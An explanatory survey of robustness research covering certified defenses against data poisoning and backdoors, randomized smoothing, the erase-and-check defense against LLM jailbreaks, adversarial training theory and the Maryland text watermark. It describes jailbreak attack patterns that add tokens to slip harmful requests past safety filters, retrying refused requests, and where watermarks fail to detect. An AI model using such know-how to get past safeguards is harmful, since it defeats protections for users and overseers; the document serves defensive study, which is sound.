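| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 images |
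| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 images |

A certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves less data for each model. Digits can be learned from 20 or 50 examples, but on CIFAR-10 even 50 parts leave each model with about 1,000 images, and accuracy falls sharply. The resulting certificate of 9 images is about 0.02% of the training set, which is little protection for a company that collects its data from the open web.

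The results improve if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and needs its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the median certificate rose to 392 changed labels, at 89.0% accuracy.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the parts of the training set overlap, so each image helps train several models. Those models rarely all vote for the winning class, so a poisoned image usually does less damage than the older proof assumed. This raised the share of certified images by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on the traffic signs.

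Other defenses may not improve much on these two methods. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true, both come within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data. The guarantee also extends to backdoors, in which a hidden pattern in a test image triggers the mistake. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the pattern must be harmless to a model trained on clean data.

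### Why larger images are harder to certify

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give equally natural guarantees for other measures of change. Kumar, Levine and colleagues, including Goldstein and Feizi, tested this mathematically in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020).

These measures are the ℓp norms. An ℓp norm raises the size of each pixel value's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2, this is straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest change counts for more, and at p = ∞ the norm equals that change. Limiting the ℓ∞ norm is therefore the usual cap on how much each pixel value can change.

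The theorem covers noise that comes independently from the same symmetric distribution for each of an image's d pixel values. For p above 2, no certificate based on p₁ and p₂ can have a radius larger than

σ / ( 2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p) ) × [ 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ ]

so for fixed noise and fixed probabilities, the limit falls as d grows. At p = ∞ it falls in proportion to 1/√d.

A classifier that uses only the sum of the pixel values shows why. An attacker who adds ε to each of the d values moves the sum by dε. The random noise partly cancels in the sum, so its spread there is only σ√d. An ε of about σ/√d therefore shifts the sum by as much as the noise does, and in a large image that is a tiny change per pixel.

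Free adversarial training kept 43.4% accuracy on ImageNet images when attacks could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. To guarantee safety under that cap, a Gaussian certificate needs a Euclidean radius of √150,528 × 2/255, or about 3. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of images at that radius. A cap of 8 would require a radius of about 12.

The theorem rules out fixing this with a differently shaped noise distribution. Several common shapes can beat Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor when p₁ is high. Uniform noise within a fixed range does worse, with a limit that falls as 1/d at p = ∞. In tests on CIFAR-10, the base classifier's accuracy depended on the amount of noise and barely on its shape.

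The formula still allows more noise on larger images, which can tolerate it because neighboring pixels repeat much of the same information. When the team compared CIFAR-10 photographs at three resolutions, the certified radius grew with resolution even for p above 2. But ImageNet images are larger and also harder to classify, and their certified radius shrank almost as fast as the formula predicts.

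Kumar and colleagues suggested adapting the noise to each input, but *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) cites a 2021 result that existing methods of this type also do worse in high dimensions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound with a factor of 1/√d for straight-line distance as well. But if σ stays fixed, the total length of Gaussian noise grows with √d and offsets that factor, so the bound matters mainly when the total noise can't grow with the size of the image.

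The theorem doesn't apply to certificates that count changed pixels, bands or training images instead of measuring how far each value moved. Counting also suits text better, since tokens have no natural distance between them.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues at Harvard and Maryland, including Feizi, applied a counting argument to jailbreaks. In their threat model, the attacker starts with a harmful request and adds up to d tokens to get it past the safeguards. A *suffix* attack puts all the added tokens at the end, an *insertion* attack puts them in one block anywhere in the prompt, and an *infusion* attack scatters them.

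The defense, *erase-and-check*, runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every version made by erasing up to d tokens in the pattern of the assumed attack. If the filter flags any version, the defense rejects the prompt. If the attacker added no more than d tokens in that pattern, one of these versions is the original request, so the defense rejects the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original. The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which can be measured without running an attack.

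A majority vote would give a much weaker guarantee. Kumar and colleagues proved that a smoothing version, which flags a prompt only if most of its erased versions look harmful, could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. A single harmful-looking version can be enough to flag a prompt because people have little reason to disguise a harmless question as a harmful one.

The cost depends on where the added tokens may go. Take a 16-token request, about average for the harmful prompts in the study, with 20 added tokens, and let the defense erase up to 20:

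| Attack | Filter calls for a prompt of n tokens | Calls in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | d + 1 | 21 |
| Insertion | roughly n × d | 531 |
| Infusion | grows like n^d | about 55 billion |

The team built two filters. One was Llama 2, Meta's open language model, instructed to label each prompt as harmful or not. The other was DistilBERT, a much smaller text model that the team trained for the task. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 and DistilBERT caught all 120 in its test set, so these are also the certified rates.

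With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%. Against insertions of up to 30 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless prompts. Infusion, where the added tokens are scattered through the prompt, took much longer to check. Erasing up to 4 tokens took 4.6 seconds, and erasing up to 6 took 28 seconds.

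The team also tried faster variants that have no guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the erased versions and caught over 90% of attacked prompts, taking 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the rest of the prompt look most harmful, and it caught 94%. Without any erasing, the same attack got every harmful prompt past the DistilBERT filter. However, the attack targeted only the filter, so an attack adapted to the whole procedure might do better.

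### Where the prompt guarantee ends

Erase-and-check can be no better than its filter. With Llama 2, the 8% of harmful requests that the filter missed have no protection, with or without added tokens. Llama 2 was instructed to answer "not harmful" whenever a request was unclear, which reduces false alarms but lets ambiguous requests through. DistilBERT's perfect score comes from only 120 requests, so its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.5%. Those requests also came from the same collection as its training examples, so the score is weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of harmful requests.

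The false alarm rates would probably be higher in real use. ChatGPT wrote the harmless prompts, which averaged about 14 tokens and asked for things like an account of Marie Curie's life. Real users paste in long documents and ask about medicines, weapons in novels and computer security. Every erased version is another chance for the filter to make a mistake, and the Llama 2 version had already become noticeably less accurate when the team stopped at 12-token insertions. Longer prompts also require more filter calls. Checking a 10,000-token document for insertions of up to 20 tokens would take about 200,000.

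A more basic limit is that the proof covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces even one word of the request, paraphrases it or translates it, erasing tokens can't restore the original. The filter may still flag the new wording as harmful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A persuasive story wrapped around an unchanged request does consist of added tokens, though usually far more than 20. Kumar and colleagues listed changes to the request itself as a problem for future work.

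### Certificates for prompts in 2025 and 2026

Later defenses have tried to cover more kinds of change more efficiently. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned to random removal in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method keeps the fixed structure of a prompt, removes random tokens from the part an attacker could have changed, and combines the model's answers. The certificate is measured in changed tokens and uses the same kind of probability formula that Levine and Feizi had used for pixels. Because models tend to do badly on text with missing tokens, the team also trained the model to handle it.

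On Llama 3, the defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter individual characters. However, the 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, and the proof applies only up to a certain number of changed tokens.

The defense in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) needs no access to a model's internals, so it can also protect closed commercial models. The paper reports success against both established and adaptive attacks.

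Some guarantees depend on assumptions about how an attack behaves, as well as on its size. The certificate for SmoothLLM, the Penn defense that randomly alters copies of a prompt, relied on the assumption that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates instead decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a small probability that the jailbreak still succeeds, estimated from data on known attacks. This makes the certificate more believable, but a new attack's success rate may decline differently.

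Erase-and-check also examines one prompt at a time, but an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (August 2026) addresses certification for whole conversations.

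## What did Penn's robustness theory establish?

Randomized smoothing can certify any classifier because its proof uses only the classifier's outputs. The Penn group worked instead from the network's weights and the training problem. Between 2019 and 2023, it produced a method for bounding a network's sensitivity more tightly, a theorem about when robustness must reduce accuracy, and three new formulations of adversarial training. Other researchers have since corrected one of these results and narrowed another.

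### Bounding a network's sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for every pair of inputs, with straight-line distance on both sides. Any upper bound on L gives certificates for all inputs at once. If the top label's score leads the runner-up's by m, the scores have to move a distance of at least m/√2 before the two are level. No change to the input shorter than m / (√2 · L) can therefore alter the label. A lead of 5 and an L of 10 certify a radius of about 0.35, and if the bound on L is ten times too large, the certificate is ten times too small.

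Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method is fast in every case. The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the most it can stretch any input, so multiplying the norms amounts to assuming that every layer receives the input it stretches most.

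Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, found tighter bounds with a method called LipSDP. The difficulty comes from the activation function, the fixed curve that a network applies to each neuron's input. Common choices such as tanh and ReLU (which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone) never slope downward and never rise more steeply than 1. If a neuron's input changes by z, its output therefore changes by some amount a between 0 and z. One quadratic inequality captures this:

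a · (z − a) ≥ 0

LipSDP keeps this inequality for each neuron and ignores everything else about the curve. It then looks for weights λ, none of them negative, such that every possible change satisfies

L² · |Δx|² − |Δf|² ≥ 2 · Σ λᵢ · aᵢ · (zᵢ − aᵢ)

where Δx and Δf are the changes in the network's input and output. The right side can't be negative, so neither can the left, and L is a valid bound. Finding the smallest such L is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) includes a short proof that, with one hidden layer, suitable weights always exist for some L.

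A tiny network from Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, shows what the method gains. It computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

The first layer copies x to two neurons, and the second subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the norm product is 2. With both λ weights and L set to 1, the left side of the LipSDP inequality minus the right side equals (Δx − a₁ − a₂)², which is never negative, so LipSDP certifies a bound of 1. The true constant is about 0.93. The norm product is too large because the first layer stretches most when both neurons move together, and the second layer cancels most of that movement.

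On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, LipSDP's bounds were tighter than those of the two earlier methods that could handle networks that deep. Its main limit was running time, which rose from 5 seconds to 12 minutes when a single hidden layer grew from 500 to 3,000 neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a network with 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness they were trying to remove.

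The paper also contained an error. Its most accurate version added weights for pairs of neurons, assuming that the quadratic inequality also holds for the difference between two neurons. Pauli and colleagues disproved this with two ReLU neurons. One neuron's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and its output stays at 0, while the other's input rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. The second neuron's output therefore rises more even though its input rises less. On the tanh network above, the paired version accepts any L greater than zero, which cannot be right because the network's output visibly changes. The versions with one weight per neuron or one per layer remain valid, and *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) builds on the corrected form.

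Most later work has tried to make the method faster. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) exploits the many zeros in the program's large matrix. *ECLipsE* (Xu, 2024) replaces that matrix with a chain of small problems, one per layer. The fastest variant solves each problem with a formula, and the approach runs up to several thousand times faster on deep networks while giving similar bounds. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP methods as much less scalable than the norm product. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) treats LipSDP and ECLipsE as the two main ways of organizing the same constraint.

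### When robustness has to cost accuracy

Adversarially trained classifiers usually do worse on clean data than ordinary ones. This could be a failure of the training methods or unavoidable. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) settled the question for a case simple enough to solve exactly.

Their data form two round bell-curve clouds of equal width, centered at μ and −μ. A share π of the points belongs to the first cloud, and the attacker may move any point by a distance of up to ε, which must be less than the length of μ. The best attack pushes each point straight toward the other cloud, which has the same effect as moving both centers inward by ε. The most robust classifier of any kind then assigns x to the first cloud when

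x · μ · (1 − ε/|μ|) > q/2, where q = ln( (1 − π)/π )

Without an attacker, ε is zero and the formula gives the ordinary best classifier. If the clouds are equally common, q is zero and the robust rule is the same as the ordinary one. An attack still causes more errors, but limiting them doesn't require giving up accuracy on clean data. If one cloud is rarer, the rules differ, and no classifier can have both the best accuracy on clean data and the best accuracy under attack. More data or a larger network would not help, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

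One of the paper's examples has a rare class with 20% of the points, centers at a distance of 1 from the origin, and ε = 0.5. The formulas give these error rates:

| Rule | Errors on clean data | Errors under attack | Rare class missed on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Best under attack | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

Under attack, the rule that is best for clean data does worse than always answering with the common class, which would be wrong 20% of the time. The robust rule avoids this by assigning most of the rare class to the common one. When three classes are arranged in a line, the middle one can be attacked from both sides, and Dobriban and colleagues found cases where the most robust classifier never predicts it. A slight change in the data can switch the best rule between predicting the middle class and never predicting it.

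However, the theorem doesn't explain the loss of accuracy in image classification. CIFAR-10's ten classes are all the same size, yet adversarial training on it still lowers clean accuracy by about ten percentage points. Real photographs also don't form the round clouds of data points that the theorem assumes.

### A limit on the clean loss

Developers often try to recover clean accuracy by adding the clean loss to the robust loss with a fixed weight. It is hard to know in advance which weight will give an acceptable accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, let the developer set a limit c on the clean loss instead. The group included Luiz Chamon, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Penn's Alejandro Ribeiro, whose earlier theory of constrained learning it used. The problem becomes

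min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ], subject to E[ ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) ] ≤ c

The *dual* of this problem turns the limit back into a weight, ν, but one that changes during training:

max over ν ≥ 0 of min over θ of [ robust loss + ν × (clean loss − c) ]

While the clean loss is above c, ν grows and the clean loss gets more weight in training. Once the clean loss falls below c, ν shrinks and the weight shifts toward robustness.

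For neural networks, solving the dual may not solve the original problem. The difference between their best values is the *duality gap*, here including the error from using a finite training set. Robey and colleagues proved that, with high probability, it is at most

Mα + (1 + ν̄) × ζ

Here M limits how fast the loss can change with the model's output, and α measures how closely some network in the family can imitate the average of any two others. ζ is the sampling error, the difference between losses on the training set and their true averages. ν̄ is the larger of two weights, one that solves the dual and one that solves an idealized version of the original problem. The gap is therefore small when the network is flexible, the training set is large and the limit is not too strict. A very small c can raise ν̄, because the paper's bound on the idealized weight grows as 1/c. The proof also needs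 a loss that is convex in the model's output and at least one network that meets the limit with some margin. It assumes that ζ shrinks with more data, which is well supported for clean losses but not proved for the robust losses of deep networks in general. The result applies to the exact solution of the dual, which training only approximates.

The same paper replaced the search for one worst perturbation with sampling. Robey and colleagues proved that the robust training problem stays the same if the attacker chooses a probability distribution over perturbations instead of a single one. Under mild conditions, the best distribution gives each perturbation a probability proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is hard to compute, so they dropped it and made the probability proportional to the loss itself. Their algorithm, DALE, draws from this distribution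 by *Langevin sampling*, which here amounts to projected gradient descent (PGD) with random noise added at each step.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value, ordinary PGD training reached 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 48.1% under a 20-step attack. DALE reached 85.0% and 50.1% with c = 0.8, and 82.1% and 51.7% with c = 1.0. The automatic weight explains only part of the improvement. With the weight ν fixed at 0.1, DALE reached 86.4% and 49.5%, better on both measures than with c = 0.5. But no fixed weight the researchers tried got above 49.5% under attack, and a limit on the loss is easier to interpret than a weight.

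### Tolerating rare failures

DALE still tries to withstand every perturbation in the budget. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues asked for less. *Probabilistic robustness* means being correct on all but a small fraction ρ of the allowed perturbations. In place of the maximum loss, training uses

u(ρ) = the smallest u for which Pr over δ [ ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) > u ] ≤ ρ

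with δ drawn at random from the budget. Suppose 98 of 100 equally likely perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and the other two give a loss of 5. The average loss is about 0.2 and the worst is 5. With ρ = 0.05, u is 0.1, because the two bad perturbations fit within the tolerance. With ρ = 0.01 they no longer fit, and u jumps to 5.

Such jumps make u hard to minimize, so the algorithm instead minimizes a smoother upper bound from finance, the *conditional value at risk*. This is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. In the example, it is 2.06 at ρ = 0.05. It equals the ordinary average at ρ = 1 and approaches the worst case as ρ approaches zero.

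For the two-cloud model, Robey and colleagues proved that probabilistic robustness requires almost no loss of accuracy in high dimensions. The best linear rule has the same form as Dobriban and colleagues' robust rule, but with a smaller distance in place of ε. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10 images, and ρ = 0.01, that distance is about 4% of ε. Random changes mostly cancel out, as they did for the toy "gibbon" classifier, so they barely move a point toward the other cloud.

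The CIFAR-10 results show both sides of this. In the table, an image counts in the third column if at least 99% of random perturbations leave its label correct:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Correct on 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| DALE | 84.8% | 82.9% | 50.0% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

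The new method kept almost all of the clean accuracy and beat every other method by more than five points in the third column. Under attack, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

The obvious objection is that an attacker doesn't draw perturbations at random but looks for the rare failures that ρ allows. A model that fails on one perturbation in a million is still broken if an attacker can follow a gradient to it. The paper defends the approach by arguing that a few rare events account for most of the drawbacks of worst-case methods, an argument with a long history in control theory and operations research. It also reports that lowering ρ improves accuracy under attack but reduces clean accuracy. The argument about rare events is a good case for tolerating rare failures when the disturbance is sensor noise or vibration, which doesn't seek out failures, but it doesn't answer the objection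 when there is an attacker.

Later evidence favors adversarial training more than the 2022 table does, even for random disturbances. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. In most cases, adversarial training gave better probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it, as well as better worst-case robustness. The specialized methods kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test results. There is a hint of this pattern in the 2022 table, where PGD training lost only about two points between clean accuracy and the third column, while the probabilistic method lost about five from a much higher starting point.

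*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combined the two approaches. It starts from a lower bound on the share of random perturbations that a model withstands. The bound is stated in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, one favoring small perturbations and the other favoring damaging ones. Written out, it is Markov's inequality. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label), every mistake has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. So if the average loss over random perturbations is 0.069, at most 10% of those perturbations can cause mistakes.

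Minimizing that average leads to a form of adversarial training that generates several adversarial examples per image and gives the most extreme ones less weight. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in the paper's tests, and the same weighting helped ordinary PGD training.

### Giving the attacker a different goal

The worst-case formula describes a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. Both sides ultimately care whether the label is right, but that yes-or-no quantity has no useful gradient, so both use the cross-entropy loss instead. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), a joint project with EPFL in Switzerland, showed that this substitute works for the defender but can mislead the attacker.

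Suppose there are ten labels and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct label a probability of 11%, one wrong label 9% and the other eight 10% each. The classifier is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. The second gives the correct label 49% and a single wrong label 51%, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximizes the loss picks the first perturbation and fails. This can happen because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor), so minimizing it forces errors down, but an attacker can increase it without causing an error.

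Robey and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a separate objective, the margin

max over δ in Δ and j ≠ y of [ f(x + δ)ⱼ − f(x + δ)ᵧ ]

which is the score of a wrong label j minus the score of the correct label y. If the largest possible margin is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example. If it isn't, none exists within the budget. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed input. Their attack, called BETA, searches for a separate perturbation for each wrong label and keeps the one with the largest margin.

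They tested BETA on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models. After 30 steps of BETA, the models' accuracy was within 0.17 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, which ran for 100 steps with five restarts. But an existing attack that also targets one wrong label at a time did as well as BETA or slightly better on all nine models. The paper therefore does more to explain why such attacks work than to provide a stronger one. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient steps may not find. BETA also needs a separate search for each wrong label, which means nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would mean 999 on ImageNet.

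Training against BETA had a clearer benefit because it greatly reduced *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack peaks partway through training and then declines. Under a ten-step attack, accuracy fell from 46.7% at its peak to 39.9% at the end of ordinary PGD training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with BETA. A developer who saves the best version of a PGD-trained model gets about the same robustness, so BETA mostly removes the need to stop training at the right moment.

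### From classifiers to chatbots

The first part of Robey's thesis covers three of these projects (constrained learning, probabilistic robustness and the non-zero-sum game). The second part applies related ideas to distribution shift. For example, one chapter presents a method that minimizes a quantile of the loss across environments, much as probabilistic robustness uses a quantile across perturbations. The third part covers attacks on language models and defenses against them.

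The theorems are hard to apply to prompts. LipSDP bounds the effect of small numerical changes, but replacing one token with another is a discrete change. Language models are also far larger than any network Fazlyab and colleagues tested. Probabilistic robustness needs a distribution of perturbations, and there is no agreed distribution of the prompts an attacker might write. BETA needs a short list of wrong labels, but a chatbot can give a harmful answer in too many wordings to list.

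Separating the attacker's search from the defender's objective still applies to chatbots, as does the objection to tolerating rare failures. A chatbot's answers are partly random, so a user who repeats a refused request may eventually get a harmful answer. If the model refuses 99% of the time and each try is independent, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

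## How does the Maryland text watermark work?

Goldstein's group soon put his idea of marking text at the source into practice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make a model favor certain words in a pattern that readers don't notice but a short program can detect. Developers can add the watermark without retraining the model, and the program can detect it without access to the model. The paper won one of six outstanding paper awards at the machine learning conference ICML, which had accepted 1,865 papers, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Strong Showing with 24 Papers and an Outstanding Paper Award*. Most watermark detectors still use the same framework or something close to it, according to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026).

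### Green words and red words

The watermark acts between the moment the model computes its logits and the moment the software picks a token. At each position, the software does the following:

1. Run the model on the text so far to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Put the previous token through a hash function to get a random-looking number.
3. Use the number as the seed of a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.
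4. Use that sequence to split the vocabulary into a *green list*, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
5. Add a constant δ to the logit of every green token, apply softmax and draw the next token.

Each split of the vocabulary depends only on the previous token, so anyone with the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild all the lists from the text alone.

Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. In the earlier example of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, making only the middle one green raises its probability from 24% to 71%.

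Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a simpler "hard" rule that bans red tokens altogether. If half the vocabulary is red, about half of a human writer's tokens will be red, and the chance of writing 16 tokens without a red one is 1 in 65,536. The rule makes the watermark very easy to detect, but it damages predictable text. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but if "Obama" is on the red list that "Barack" produces, the model can never write the former president's name.

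The "soft" rule in step 5 avoids this. If "Obama" is red and has a 99% probability, it still has about a 93% probability after every alternative gets the bonus. The bonus has a large effect only where several tokens were already plausible, and the reader is unlikely to notice which of those the software picked.

### Counting the green tokens

The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It then calculates how likely such a count would be if the writer knew nothing about the lists.

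In that case each token is green with probability γ, like the toss of a biased coin. One toss adds γ to the count on average, with a variance of γ(1 − γ). If the tosses are independent, both quantities add up over T tokens. The expected count is then γT, and its standard deviation is the square root of Tγ(1 − γ). The *z-score* is the number of standard deviations by which the observed count exceeds the expected one:

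z = (green count − γT) / √( Tγ(1 − γ) )

The paper opens with a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, made with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. A human writer would use about 9 green tokens, but the passage has 28. The standard deviation is √6.75, or about 2.6, so z is 19/2.6, or 7.3 (the paper's figure gives 7.4). The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion, using a bell curve, which approximates coin tosses poorly this far from the average. The exact coin-toss probability is about 5 in 100 billion. Both probabilities are small enough to rule out coincidence for this passage, but the gap shows that the chance of a false positive can be much higher than the z-score suggests.

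In their main tests, Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged any text with a z-score above 4. On the bell curve, this gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, so a detector checking a million human essays would wrongly flag about 30. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.07, so the threshold is about 128.

### Why memorized text and code escape

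How many green tokens a watermarked text contains depends on how much choice the model had. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this choice with *spike entropy*:

S = Σ pₖ / (1 + m·pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability of token k before watermarking, and m is a constant that depends on γ and δ. The denominator shrinks the contribution of tokens that are already likely, because they have little room to gain from the bonus. The expected number of green tokens in the text is then at least

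T × S* × γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

where S* is the average spike entropy over the T positions. At γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, m is 0.76 and the last factor is 0.88. The table applies the formula to texts in which every position has the same set of probabilities:

| Token probabilities at each position | Spike entropy | Expected green share, at least | Tokens needed to expect z = 4, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
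| One token at 100% | 0.57 | 50% | No amount is enough |
| 99% and 1% | 0.57 | 51% | About 115,000 |
| 67%, 24% and 9% | 0.73 | 64% | About 190 |
| Eight equally likely tokens | 0.91 | 80% | About 43 |
| 50,000 equally likely tokens | 1.00 | 88% | About 28 |

In the first row, the watermarked text has the same share of green tokens as human writing, so a detector that counts green tokens cannot distinguish the two.

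Memorized text is close to that case. In one example from the paper, the model continued a sports report by reproducing an athlete's original quotation, with or without the watermark, and the watermarked version had a z-score of −1.1. The detector was arguably right, since a person wrote those words. The opening of a standard programming loop also leaves the model almost no choice. Text that follows a template, such as a list of hockey results with dates and times, had a z-score of only 2.4.

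In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), the Maryland team and partners in Germany, Italy and New York tested more kinds of text. Watermarks were weakest in code from GitHub, and legal documents also scored low. Of the three models tested, Vicuna, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, had the lowest z-scores. This is a practical problem because most people use models tuned this way, and tuning tends to make their output more predictable.

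Watermarking predictable text remained an open problem in 2026. *SSG* (2026) tries to split the vocabulary into two lists with balanced logits, which makes it less likely that all the plausible tokens fall in the same list. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) deals with tasks whose instructions tightly restrict what the model may write.

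### How well it worked, and what it cost

The original experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta. The team cut news-like web texts short, had the model continue them for about 200 tokens, and collected around 500 continuations for each setting. With γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and ordinary random sampling, the detector caught 98.4% of texts at a threshold of z = 4. The detection rate fell to 76.7% with a weaker bonus of δ = 1 and rose to 99.6% with a stronger one of δ = 5.

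The watermarked texts had an average spike entropy of 0.807, for which the formula gives a minimum of 142 green tokens out of 200. They had 159.5 on average. Most of the watermarked texts that the detector missed were predictable, and it caught all of those outside the quarter with the lowest spike entropy.

*Beam search* keeps several candidate continuations and finally chooses the one with the highest overall score. Because green tokens now have higher scores, the search can find a sentence that is both fluent and rich in them. With four candidates, detection rose further, to 99.6%.

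No run produced more than one false alarm on human text. But each run included only about 500 human texts, which is far too few to confirm a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000.

The team used the larger OPT-2.7B to measure the quality of the texts by *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The watermark has no effect on perplexity when the next token is certain or when all tokens are equally likely, so any increase comes from the cases in between. Stronger settings raised perplexity under ordinary sampling but barely raised it with eight-way beam search.

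The paper also proves a limit on how much the watermark can harm text quality. Averaged over random lists, the watermark can raise a token's probability by at most a factor of 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ. The average surprise per token, meaning minus the logarithm of its probability under the unmarked model, can therefore grow by at most the same factor. At the usual settings the factor is 4.2, so the bound is too loose to be much use for judging real quality.

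On trivia questions, the watermark lowered the share of exact answers from 37.4% to 33.6% for one model and from 29.6% to 25.9% for another. The answers were too short for the watermark to be detected, with average z-scores below 0.5. In the follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right answer, and a Llama 2 chat model's score barely changed, from 52.3% to 51.7%.

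Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues at Inria, Imatag and Meta tested how watermarking affects a model's performance on six benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and factual questions. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), they found that the green list lowered the average score of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 20.5 to 19.1, but that of a 30-billion-parameter model only from 32.6 to 32.2. A method by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson left the averages almost unchanged. It is a *distortion-free watermark*, which changes the source of randomness but not the probabilities with which the model chooses words.

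### Repeated phrases cause false alarms

The z-test assumes that each token's color is chosen independently, but a repeated phrase gets the same colors each time. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that contains "Barack Obama" 30 times has 30 green tokens from one random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested counting each pair of tokens only once.

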